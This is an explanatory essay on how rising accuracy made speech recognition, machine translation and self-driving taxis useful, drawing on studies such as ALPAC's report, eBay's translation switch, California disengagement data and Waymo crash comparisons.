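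YouTube introduced automatic captions in 2009, Apple released Siri in 2011, and Amazon released Alexa in 2014, all before Google reported an error rate of 8%. By May 2016, Google said that 20% of searches in its mobile app and on Android phones in the United States were spoken. Surveys by NPR and Edison Research found that 16% of American adults owned a smart speaker at the end of 2017 and 35% did in 2022. Ownership grew rapidly, but the growth continued for years after Microsoft presented its results as human-level.

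Several things besides accuracy made speech more useful. Larson and Mowatt had suggested in 2003 that speech might appeal to users of devices without full-size keyboards, and smartphones later gave most people such a device. Smart speakers also needed microphones that worked across a room, which is a hard problem. When Pan and colleagues re-recorded their videos with a distant microphone, the same recogniser's error rate rose from 20% to 35%.

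Speed matters too, since people won't wait long for a reply. The systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested typically delivered the final text within 0.3 to 0.8 seconds of the end of the speech. An assistant also has to work out what the user wants, because it can recognise every word and still set the wrong alarm. The World Economic Forum's *This computer isn't perfect. So it understands speech as well as you* (2017), which covered Microsoft's result, noted that computers still couldn't follow instructions as accurately as people.

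For captions and transcripts, the biggest change may have been the time needed to make them. IBM's human transcribers took 12 to 14 hours to transcribe each hour of conversation, not including checking. The top system in Srivastav and colleagues' ranking takes about seven seconds. Apple now transcribes millions of podcast episodes. Few of them would have been worth 12 hours of a person's time, so without these imperfect transcripts, most would have none.

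### Does 99% accuracy change everything?

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, made the best-known claim that a small gain in accuracy would transform the use of speech recognition. According to CIO's *Future of mobile, IoT driven by speech recognition*, he called 99% accuracy "a game changer" and told a conference in Sydney that people would go from barely using the technology to using it all the time as accuracy rose from 95% to 99% and beyond.

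The arithmetic partly supports this. Raising word accuracy from 95% to 99% removes four in five errors and increases the share of perfect ten-word messages from 60% to 90%. In the dictation example, it doubles the user's speed if each correction takes 20 seconds. If each takes five seconds, the gain is only about 30%, and dictation at 95% accuracy is already more than twice as fast as typing.

Ng also co-authored Ruan's study, and its results count against the claim. Speech was nearly three times as fast as typing when the recognizer got about 96% of characters right in English and 90% in Mandarin. Word accuracy in English was probably lower than 96%, because one wrong character makes the whole word wrong. If speed were all that mattered, people would have had good reason to switch well before accuracy reached 99%.

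Viewers' ratings of captions don't show a jump above 95% accuracy either. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), people rated how understandable captions were at four error rates. Ratings were significantly better at 4.9% than at 9.5%, but did not differ significantly between 4.9% and 2.2%. The study was small and used a different video clip for each error rate, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

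Google's figures suggest that many people were already using speech at lower accuracy, since a fifth of those mobile searches were spoken when its reported error rate was about 8%. A search is short and easy to repeat, so a mistake matters little. People also type for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as not wanting colleagues to overhear.

Ng's claim is more plausible when errors are hard to notice or fix. His example was someone sending a text message while driving home. A driver can't safely read and correct the message, so it has to be right the first time. But car noise makes recognition harder, so a system that is 99% accurate in a quiet room may fall well short of that on the road.

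Even if use did change completely between 95% and 99% accuracy, the change could have been slow. The error rate would have to fall from 5% to 1%, which means halving 2.3 times. At the pace Google reported between July 2016 and May 2017, this would take about two and a half years. At the average pace on the Switchboard test between 2000 and 2017, it would take about 22 years.

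## Machine translation: when imperfect translations became useful

The accuracy at which machine translation becomes worthwhile depends on its use. A clumsy translation may be good enough for someone checking whether a Japanese listing is for a camera or a camera case, but not for a hospital sending a patient home with instructions for a medicine. A system may be good enough to give readers the gist, to translate texts on one narrow subject, to produce drafts for *post-editing* (correcting a machine translation by hand), or to produce translations that can be published unchecked. These uses became worthwhile decades apart.

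BLEU, the usual automatic score for translation quality, measures how many of the words and short phrases in a machine translation also appear in a human translation of the same text. It doesn't measure usefulness, because a good translation in different words scores badly and a missing "not" hardly lowers the score.

### Russian science in the 1960s

In the 1950s and 1960s, US government agencies funded research on translating Russian scientific papers by computer. *Language and Machines* (1966), a report by ALPAC, a committee that advised those agencies, found the results disappointing. One system translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and another printed "onion/bow", so the reader had to choose between the two meanings.

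People could still get the gist of a raw machine translation. In a test on physics texts, its readers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When people corrected the machine output first, readers were 11% slower and their comprehension was 13% lower. In the earth sciences, these corrections hardly improved comprehension, which was 25% lower than with human translations before correction and 23% lower after.

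Whether raw output was worth using depended on how many people would read it. A human translation costs more, but the buyer pays for it once, while every reader of a raw translation loses time. According to the translation company Pangeanic, ALPAC calculated that human translation was cheaper for documents with more than 20 readers. This calculation assumed that raw output took twice as long to read. If it took only 21% longer, the break-even point would be about 95 readers, though this ignores readers' misunderstandings.

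ALPAC also asked 23 translators to translate one excerpt from a Russian book on cybernetics and post-edit a machine translation of another.

| Translators | Translating, words per minute | Post-editing, words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Four fastest | 16.3 | 10.4 |
| All 23 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Four slowest | 5.3 | 8.5 |

Machine translation saved no time on average, but it slowed the fastest translators by 36% and sped up the slowest by 60%. (ALPAC gives the second figure as 37%, apparently because it divided the gain by the post-editing speed.) Chance probably exaggerates the contrast, since people who do unusually well or badly on one test tend to be closer to average on the next. Even so, machine translation seems to have passed the break-even point for some translators but not others.

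The West German armed forces' translation agency was already saving time with a much simpler use of computers, printing a glossary of the technical terms in each text. In an experiment with only four people, translators took 66% longer on average without the glossary and made a third fewer errors with it.

Human translators were also easy to find. According to Hutchins (1996), ALPAC found that one government service had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 a month. ALPAC saw no pressing need for machine translation and thought a sudden breakthrough very unlikely. Research funding fell after the report.

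### Canada's weather bulletins

ALPAC had noticed that computers translated selected text better. A 1954 demonstration had produced readable sentences such as "TNT is produced from coal", while systems built ten years later translated ordinary scientific papers poorly. Weather bulletins are nearly as uniform as the sentences in that demonstration, and Canada's government has to issue them in both English and French.

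Translators working by hand had to return each bulletin within 30 minutes, and most sentences followed the same few patterns, so translators got bored and made many errors (Kittredge 1981). In May 1975, the federal Translation Bureau hired a University of Montreal group to automate the job, and the group delivered a first version a year later (Thouin 1981). The system, Météo, did most of the translation and left the hardest problems to a translator.

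By 1984, Météo was translating over 11,000 words a day, or about four million a year (Macklovitch, 1984). That was equal to only 1.5% of what the Bureau translated in 1981–82. Météo was very useful within its narrow subject but made little difference to translation as a whole.

Weather alerts took much longer to automate. *The Long-Term Forecast for Weather Bulletin Translation* reported that newer statistical methods could match Météo on bulletins, but people were still translating the alerts. By 2022–23, a machine was producing the first draft, according to the Meteorological Service of Canada's *Request for Information*. The service issued about 39,300 alerts and bulletins that year, averaging 55 words each, and the translators had two minutes or less for 90% of the most urgent jobs. The service is now seeking AI software to replace the translators, according to *It's Weathermen v. Machines*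 in Blacklock's Reporter.

Alerts and routine forecasts are both about the weather, so subject matter alone can't explain the gap of more than 45 years. One likely reason is that a wrong word in a storm warning can do far more harm than one in a routine forecast.

### Free translation on the web

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey dates free web translation to Babel Fish in 1997, followed by Google Translate in 2006 and its phone app in 2010. Most people who used these services would never have hired a translator to read a foreign web page. Without the services they would not have understood the page, so even a poor translation could be worth having.

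People already used machine translation heavily before neural networks improved its quality. In early 2016, Canadian civil servants were using Google Translate more than a million times a week, according to the head of the Translation Bureau in e2f's *Canada, Cats & Dogs, and Machine Translation*. They had professional translators available, but Google Translate was free and gave them an answer at once.

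The same readers can need different levels of quality for different purposes. Bowker asked members of Canada's official-language minority communities to judge machine translations. Raw or quickly edited output suited people who only wanted information, but when the translation also had a cultural purpose, thorough post-editing was the minimum participants would accept.

### When post-editing began to save time

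By 2010, post-editing could save professional translators a lot of time. *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing* (Plitt and Masselot, 2010) reports a test at Autodesk, a software company that translated its products into up to 20 languages. The researchers trained a statistical system on the company's own past translations. Twelve translators then spent two days translating from English into French, Italian, German or Spanish, first from scratch and then by post-editing, while software timed every sentence.

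All eleven translators whose results counted were faster at post-editing, by between 20% and 131%. The average gain was 74%, which saved them 43% of their time. Slower translators gained more, as in ALPAC's experiment, but now even the fastest benefited. Reviewers who didn't know which method had produced a text found fewer errors in the post-edited work.

The design may have made post-editing look somewhat better than it was, because the translators always did it second, after getting used to the material and the software. Plitt and Masselot also removed the 1.6% of sentences that took more than five minutes each, which accounted for 22% of the recorded time.

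BLEU and three other measures of how much the translators changed did not predict their speed. The fastest post-editor made the most changes.

Other companies saw smaller gains in the same period. Vasiljevs (2011) cites increases of 5–10% at Microsoft and 22–51% at Adobe. In an experiment on translating into Basque, Aranberri (2014) found that people with no professional training benefited more than translators did. Post-editing therefore became worthwhile at different times for different people, companies and languages, so its use could spread gradually even though each translator had to choose whether or not to use it.

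### A modest improvement at eBay

The clearest test of whether a modest gain in accuracy can have a large economic effect comes from eBay. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018) studied the site's 2014 switch from Microsoft's Bing Translator to its own statistical system. Starting in May, the new system translated searches by shoppers in Spanish-speaking Latin America into English, and starting in July, it translated the titles of the items they found into Spanish.

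eBay had three linguists judge both systems' translations of the 500 most common searches. By majority vote, the linguists accepted 84.4% of Bing's translations and 91.4% of the new system's. Bing had translated "celulares" as "cellular", for example, while the new system translated it as "cell phones". The improvement of seven percentage points cut the number of rejected translations by 45%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then measured how much US exports through eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America changed after the switch, and subtracted the change in exports to countries that did not get the new system. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between countries and anything that affects all countries at once, such as Christmas shopping.

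| Comparison | Rise in exports, six months before and after | Rise in exports, twelve months before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items, against other countries on eBay | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| Dollar value, against other countries on eBay | 13.1% | 17.0% |
| Dollar value, against all US exports to the same region | 11.8% | 13.3% |

The last row is a check on whether sellers merely diverted goods from other countries to Latin America. The later journal version of *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* lowers the headline estimate to 10.9%. Brynjolfsson told SciTechDaily that this is the effect one would expect from making the world 26% smaller.

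Exports rose most where one would expect translation to matter most. In the 2018 version, exports rose 18.7% for varied goods such as clothing and antiques, but about 12.5% for standard products such as phones. The increase was also larger for inexperienced buyers and cheap items, and each extra word in an item's title added 1.3 percentage points to the increase.

This is good evidence that the new system caused the rise. Exports to the two groups of countries had moved in parallel for a year before the switch, and the number of new buyers in Latin America didn't rise unusually, as it might have if eBay had started advertising more there. But the study can't separate the effect of better searches from the effect of better titles, and the linguists judged only searches. It also doesn't show whether shoppers bought more overall or bought on eBay what they would otherwise have bought elsewhere.

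The study also doesn't show that eBay had crossed a threshold, because it compares only two levels of accuracy. If sales were proportional to the number of correctly translated searches, they would have risen by 8.3% (91.4/84.4 = 1.083). Better titles could account for the rest of the published 10.9% increase. The gain was sudden in calendar time because eBay switched systems for everyone at once and shoppers had nothing new to learn.

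### Google's switch to neural networks

Older statistical systems translated a sentence phrase by phrase and joined the results. In 2016, Google introduced a neural network that read the whole sentence before translating it. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports about 60% fewer translation errors than the previous system on several popular language pairs. This figure is based on people's ratings of translations side by side, not a count of wrong words.

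Cutting errors by 60% adds about 0.4 of a nine of reliability. To see what this could mean for publishing without review, suppose serious errors also fell by 60% and occur independently.

| Serious errors per document, old system | Documents without one, old system | Documents without one, new system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 37% | 67% |
| 3 | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 2% |

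Machine translations of short, simple texts were often good enough already, and those of long or difficult texts still needed a reviewer, so the biggest change was for texts in between.

Translators' employment doesn't show a clear break in 2016, although this invention removed most errors at once and so was a good candidate to make the use of machine translation jump. In the United States, growth in the number of translators and interpreters nearly stopped around 2010, and their pay relative to other workers peaked at about the same time, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. The newspaper finds a second turning point when large language models arrived.

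*Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) provides more evidence that the older technology mattered. It compares 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released its app in 2010. Translator employment and demand for workers who speak foreign languages both did worse where people showed more interest in Google Translate. Frey estimates that this led to about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. Places that adopt Google Translate quickly may differ in other ways, though the paper tests for this with an instrumental variable (a factor meant to affect employment only through adoption) and placebo comparisons.

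The use of machine translation therefore seems to have grown as it became accurate enough for one task after another, with no single jump when neural systems arrived. Before 2016, it was already good enough for weather bulletins, casual web reading, Autodesk's post-editing and eBay's searches. A jump in use might still not show up in employment figures, because firms take time to change contracts and much of the new use never competed with translators.

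### Language models and translators' pay

Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users (Colliander, 2026, *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*). In China, companies complete nearly 30% of their translation tasks with technology alone, and people post-edit machine output for about 40%, according to figures a translation school's dean gave 樊 in June (2026, *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*).

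Demand for human translators has fallen sharply. The Financial Times reports that translators' share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak, and that new translation projects on large online marketplaces fell by nearly half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. These marketplaces may have changed faster than the rest of the trade because freelancers have no long-term contracts.

Agencies have also cut rates, arguing that post-editing is faster. One subtitle agency used to offer $5 per minute of video and now offers $1.50. One translator said per-word rates had fallen by about 50% in legal, financial and academic translation.

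Autodesk's results allow a rough estimate of how such cuts affect hourly pay. A translator who works 74% faster at half the old rate earns 13% less per hour (1.74 × 0.5 = 0.87). If the rate falls from $5 to $1.50, as it did for the subtitles, the same translator earns 48% less. To earn as much per hour as before, the translator would have to work 3.3 times as fast, and even the translator who gained the most at Autodesk was only 2.3 times as fast. Better drafts may allow larger gains today, but one translator told the newspaper that checking a machine's work thoroughly is two or three times harder than translating.

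The Financial Times reports that experienced translators are refusing post-editing work and less skilled people are taking it. This would be expected if the pattern ALPAC found still holds, because a flat rate per word for post-editing is a worse deal for fast translators than for slow ones. In 1966, eleven of ALPAC's translators were willing to post-edit for less than their normal rate, and ten of them would have earned less per hour as a result.

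### Medical, legal and literary work

Machine translation errors have also become harder to spot. According to Colliander, experts warn that the more natural a translation sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter. An executive at the translation company Smartling, interviewed for Chain of Thought's *Does AI replace human translators?* (2026), says that the remaining errors are factual and cultural, not grammatical, and that quality drops in languages with less training data. For example, if a reviewer caught nine of the ten serious errors an old system left in a report, but catches only one of the two a new system leaves, one serious error still reaches the reader.

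This helps explain why some buyers still hire people. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, follows four translators. Rates for written translation have fallen from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200 or less. But one of the four, who runs a company specialising in medical work, can charge up to 8,000 yuan for a day's interpreting, compared with 3,500 in 2017. This is only one company's rate, and interpreting a confidential medical meeting involves more than translating words.

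In publishing, machines draft translations but people still check them. The news agency La Presse Canadienne built its own translation system in 2018, and its journalists review every text before publication, though Poirier and Roy found that they still miss some errors. The dean whom 樊 quotes says that no reputable publisher prints raw machine translations. Many literary translators used to assume that AI could not manage the style and emotion of literature, but Latin American Literature Today's *Are Translators Necessary?* (2025) warns that they too may lose work as publishers try to cut costs.

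Legal translators have kept some work because of rules as well as the consequences of errors. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted by Chemjobber (2023), describes a translator whose documents sometimes go to courts or agencies that require a human expert to sign off on them. The halved rates in legal translation suggest that machines now write many of the drafts. Where the law requires a human signature, more accurate machine translation can reduce the translator's work, but it can't replace the translator until the law changes.

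## Self-driving cars: disengagement rates and the removal of the driver

Someone supervising a self-driving car has to be watching the road when the car makes a mistake, whereas a translator can correct a machine's draft an hour later. Supervising the car therefore takes as many hours as driving it, and a taxi company saves no wages until its cars can travel with nobody behind the wheel. If gradual gains in reliability ever make a technology suddenly useful, they should do so for self-driving taxis.

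### Counting disengagements

In 2014, California began letting companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a trained driver inside, provided they reported how often the self-driving mode failed. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a *disengagement* as a deactivation of that mode because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. For cars without a driver, a disengagement meant switching the technology off for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

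Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, filed one of the first disengagement reports. Over 14 months, its drivers took over 272 times after technology failures and 69 more times by their own decision, according to Automotive Fleet.

The table gives average miles between disengagements for some of the best-known companies. Cruise belonged to General Motors, and Zoox belongs to Amazon. The figures come from Techwire and Axios' *By the numbers* (2019) for 2017 and 2018; Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021) for 2019 and 2020; TechYes for 2021; The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024); and Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* for 2025. Each reporting year ends in November.

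| Year | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox | Nuro | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,595 | 1,254 | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 | – | – | 1.1 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | 1,596 | 2,022 | 118 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | 1,627 | 5,034 | 145 |
| 2021 | about 7,900 | about 42,000 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 17,311 | none reported | 177,602 | – | 142 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | closed | 60,682 | 646 | – |

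Until 2020, Waymo's disengagements per mile halved about every 15 months and Cruise's about every eight. Waymo's rate then nearly quadrupled in one year, and five years later it still hadn't returned to its 2020 level.

Waymo blamed the bad year on the introduction of a new vehicle. A good company's rate could also stop improving because California required these reports only for cars under a testing permit. Once a company had a version good enough to carry paying passengers, it could run that version under a deployment permit, and those miles were no longer included in the statistics. The remaining test miles came increasingly from new vehicles and unfamiliar roads.

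Disengagement rates are hard to compare between companies because each company decided for itself what to report. As The Robot Report explains, a driver may grab the wheel because the car seems about to make a mistake, and a simulation may later show that the car would have coped. Only some companies would report that event. Companies also tested in different conditions, from quiet roads to busy city centres.

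Several of the best rates are based on only a few disengagements. Zoox averaged 177,602 miles per disengagement in 2023, but it had only four disengagements, and a fifth would have cut the average to about 142,000. In 2021, the Chinese company AutoX had the best rate, with a single disengagement in 50,100 miles. Inside Autonomous Vehicles reports that an analyst took that result "with a pinch of salt".

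### Did the rate predict when the driver would leave?

Waymo got its Californian permit to test without a driver in late 2018, when it averaged about 11,000 miles per disengagement. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, while its Californian average was rising towards 30,000 miles. But it began driverless operation in San Francisco in 2022, just after that average had dropped to 7,900 miles. In 2023, Zoox averaged ten times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo but drove only 11,263 test miles without a driver, compared with Waymo's 1.2 million. Cruise reported no disengagements in 2.6 million test miles that year, but lost its driverless permits before the year ended.

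No single threshold fits these cases. A very bad rate suggested that a company was far from removing the driver. Apple, for example, had a disengagement every 142 miles in 2023 and no permit for driverless testing, and nobody would have expected it to need one soon. But once companies averaged more than a few thousand miles between disengagements, the rate was almost useless for predicting which of them would remove the driver, or when.

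The leading companies disputed the value of disengagement rates at the time. Claims Journal (2020) quotes Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, calling it a myth that disengagements meaningfully indicate whether a car is ready for commercial use. Waymo made a similar objection while it had the best rate of any large tester, so it wasn't just excusing a poor score.

California has since agreed with them. In April 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that abolish disengagement reports. The department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old reports gave no meaningful safety insights because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The old definition was supposed to cover only failures and takeovers that safety required, so these had evidently been hard to tell apart from other takeovers.

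Companies must now report the following, as the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) sets out:

- system failures, meaning malfunctions that stop the car from driving itself reliably and make a test driver take over
- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away
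- hard braking during tests on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more
- crashes and total miles, including those of cars already carrying passengers

Immobilisation is a failure that matters once the driver is gone, because only a person in the driver's seat can move a stuck car within seconds.

### Why an empty driver's seat changes the cost

Suppose a taxi averages 15 miles an hour and its safety driver earns $25 an hour, so the driver costs about $1.67 a mile. At Waymo's 2020 rate, the driver would take over once every 2,000 hours, or about once in a working year, and the company would be paying $50,000 for that one intervention. If the car became ten times as reliable, the driver would intervene once a decade but would still cost $1.67 a mile.

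A self-driving car saves the cost of a driver only when it can run without one. An envelope with an unclear address can be set aside for a person to check, but a car travelling at 40 miles an hour can't wait for someone to identify a pedestrian.

A driverless car that cannot determine what to do can sometimes stop for help, however, and Waymo employs remote staff to provide it. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that they dealt with 161,824 such stops in California between July and September 2026, or about one every 200 miles. Waymo's test drivers took over once every 19,234 miles in 2025. The two fleets differ, but it seems that Waymo removed its drivers while the cars still needed human help far more often than they needed a driver to take over.

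If each stop takes three minutes of a remote worker's time at the same $25 an hour, the help costs about 0.6 cents a mile. The real cost is higher because demand for help comes in bursts. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic signals and left Waymo cars stopped in the road. Even so, replacing a driver with remote help could remove nearly all of the $1.67.

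Before removing the driver, a company therefore needs a car that can recognise situations it can't handle and stop somewhere safe, which is a narrower requirement than perfect driving. Operating limits make this easier, since a company can begin in one city, leave out the freeways and add harder conditions later. Each car still loses its driver all at once, but the company can start on the easiest roads.

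### How many miles it takes to prove that a car is safe

Americans die on the roads at a rate of about one for every 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes a hundred decisions a mile, that is one fatal outcome in ten billion decisions, or ten nines of reliability. (Many deaths involve drunk, tired or distracted drivers, so a careful sober person does better still.)

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked in 2016 how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. The calculation is the formula pⁿ again, with a mile as the step. Suppose the cars are exactly as dangerous as people. Their chance of covering n miles without a death is

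(1 − 1/100,000,000)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n/100,000,000).

If the cars drive far enough without a death that this chance falls to 5%, we can reject with 95% confidence the idea that they are at least as dangerous as human drivers. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives n = 100,000,000 × ln 20, or about 300 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used a slightly higher death rate and got 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years to cover 300 million miles.

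That requirement assumes nobody dies during the test. One death raises it to 474 million miles, and two raise it to 630 million. To measure the death rate to within about 20%, testers would need to observe roughly 96 deaths, which would take almost ten billion miles at the human drivers' rate.

Less serious events are much quicker to measure. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, gives crash rates for human drivers on ordinary streets in the areas where Waymo operates. The same formula converts these rates into distances.

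| Event | Human rate | Miles without one needed to show parity |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 4.06 per million miles | 0.74 million |
| Crash with an injury | 1.49 per million miles | 2 million |
| Death (national rate) | about 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million |

California's new rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for a car of ordinary weight. An average human driver would have about an 82% chance of covering that distance on those streets without a police-reported crash, so meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety by itself. The DMV also asks companies for a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

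Waymo drove only 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020. That was too few to show that its cars killed fewer people than human drivers did, and no small test fleet could have driven enough. Waymo had to remove the driver based on other evidence, such as simulations and supervised driving, and then collect the statistical proof from a commercial service. A regulator that required this proof first would probably never have allowed the service needed to collect it.

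### Driverless service from 2020 to 2026

In February 2018, Insurance Journal reported that self-driving cars might not be on the roads in large numbers for a decade or more, and that regulators had not decided how safe they had to be. Waymo's public service in Phoenix began two years later. The next table shows the growth in Waymo's driverless miles. The figures up to 2024 come from Teoh and colleagues or are calculated from their crash rates, and the last row uses the 271-million-mile total from Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*.

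| Period | Miles without a driver | New areas |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.07 million | Phoenix |
| 2021–2022 | about 1 million | San Francisco |
| 2023 | about 9 million | Los Angeles |
| 2024 | about 40 million | Austin |
| January 2025 to June 2026 | about 220 million | Atlanta, Miami and others |

Waymo's yearly mileage more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2024. Over the following 18 months, its cars covered miles at an average of about 3.7 times the 2024 rate. According to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), Waymo had a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas and at least 3,800 cars by September 2026. Herger's estimate of four million rides a month assumes that cars everywhere are as busy as those in San Francisco. Waymo's own figure is more than half a million rides a week, which is closer to two million a month.

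California publishes the best ride data. Waymo completed 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier. That is fast growth for a taxi company, but much slower than a few years before, when mileage was growing fourfold annually. There were also fewer rides in summer than in spring.

A taxi without a driver still has other running costs. Even when empty, it needs electricity and maintenance, and it sometimes stops and needs help. Hubbard calculates that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California between July and September had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Some of those miles were driven to pick someone up, but the number of miles driven with no ride assigned had risen by half.

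### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo says that over 271 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo has reason to choose a flattering comparison, so the study by Teoh and colleagues is a useful outside check.

Companies had to report almost any contact between a self-driving car and something else, but people often don't tell the police about small crashes. So the researchers read the descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They dropped those that weren't crashes, didn't happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving. For the rest, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% met that standard, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no driver.

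| Police-reportable crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result comes from only two crashes, so it is weak evidence. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove still gives a reduction of about 67%, so the overall figure is not simply a result of Waymo driving more in safer cities.

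Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The agreement is encouraging because the methods differ. To account for unreported human crashes, Waymo's researchers have estimated their number and added them, whereas Teoh and colleagues left out the minor Waymo crashes. The two results aren't fully independent, though, since both rely on Waymo's count of its own miles and cover some of the same driving.

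Almost half of Waymo's cars in these crashes were empty, which also lowers its injury figures because there were fewer people to hurt. Among the empty cars, 81% of crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% among the occupied ones. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public, but it doesn't mean that the car drives better.

Death rates are much harder to compare. Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles the study covers. Human drivers on the same kinds of street were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of driving that far without one.

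MIT researcher Bryan Reimer raises another problem in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the 271 million miles were driven by cars that have since been altered. This is a serious objection to comparisons of death rates, but a weaker one for common crashes. Waymo now drives about 370,000 miles a day in California alone, so a few weeks there would be enough to compare a new version's injury rate with that of human drivers. Collecting 300 million miles there to compare death rates would take more than two years, and Waymo will have changed the software many times by then.

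Reimer also thinks that matching human drivers isn't enough, and that cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" for the service to expand. Waymo's record in Los Angeles County suggests why. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the company's crashes there rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, even as its crash rate per mile fell. Most were minor, and in many the Waymo was standing still. But people notice the number of crashes, and if a city will tolerate only a fixed number a month, crashes per mile must halve every time the fleet's mileage doubles.

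### Tesla's different route

Tesla has tried to reach driverless cars by selling driver assistance to ordinary motorists. Crowe notes that Tesla did not have to include its "Full Self-Driving" system in California's disengagement reports, because the system legally counts as assistance and the owner has to supervise it. We therefore have no comparable disengagement data for Tesla. In late 2025, its Robotaxi service still used human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*.

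Tesla's customers supervise its cars for free, because they would have been sitting in the driver's seat anyway, and their driving can expose the rare failures that must be fixed to continue Karpathy's march of nines. Waymo had to pay test drivers until it could run its cars without them.

In principle, Tesla's route also makes a sudden change more likely. Waymo has to buy cars and prepare a service for each new city. If Tesla had software that was safe without supervision, the company could send it to many existing cars in a few weeks. But those cars go almost everywhere, so the software would have to handle far more kinds of road than Waymo's did in Phoenix. Tesla could still release it in a few places first, and then its growth would look more like Waymo's.

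### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023, California's utilities commission allowed Cruise to run a commercial service in San Francisco at all hours. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency workers, frozen at junctions and collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then started again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing its video before the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise never again carried passengers without a driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

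The crash contributed to the end of Cruise, but the company had also lost the regulator's trust through earlier incidents and the dispute over the video. Unlike a crash rate, a decision about a permit is all or nothing. Cruise had driven more than two million driverless test miles in the reporting year, and its permitted driverless mileage then fell to zero in a day.

### How construction zones closed the freeways

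Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. It stopped them in May 2026 because its cars kept driving into construction zones. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents on closed sections of freeway. After making changes, it began gradually resuming freeway rides in late July.

The changes did not solve the problem. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway rides nationwide. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating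 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo said the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Its low crash rate does not conflict with the ban, partly because the study by Teoh and colleagues includes no freeway miles. The problem might barely show up even in a study that did include them.

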